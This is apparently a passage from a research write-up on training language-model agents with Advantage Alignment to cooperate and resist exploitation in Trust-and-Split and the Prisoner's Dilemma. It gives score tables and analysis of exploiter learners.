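| First player and second player | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

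Against a greedy player, the Advantage Alignment agent scores 1.3 points a round less than a greedy agent would, while an unconditional cooperator scores 10 less. The agent's score with a copy of itself includes the two training runs out of eight that ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The agent also exploits unconditional cooperators to some extent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of the agent averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3.

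Averaged over eight training runs, a new Qwen learner trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate and never made the kind of gain that the earlier exploiter had made against GPT-OSS-120B. The same learning method had succeeded against two other models, so its failure here is evidence that Advantage Alignment made the agents harder to exploit.

However, greed is fairly easy to deter in Trust-and-Split. A player with the losing hand who demands all ten coins from an honest partner gets five of them, worth only 5 points, while the partner loses 50. If both players are then greedy for a single round, the cheat scores 22.5 points less on average than under cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by defecting and loses only 2 in a round of mutual defection. An agent could therefore punish far too weakly for the Prisoner's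 Dilemma and still make cooperation worthwhile in Trust-and-Split.

Even there, cooperating in every round is not quite the best response to an agent that retaliates only in later rounds. A player that can recognize the last round can demand all the coins in it without being punished. This would gain the player 2.5 points a game on average, compared with about 500 from full cooperation, so a learner could easily miss it.

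The training method may need adjustment to work on other models. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3 7B broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's answers no longer followed the required format.
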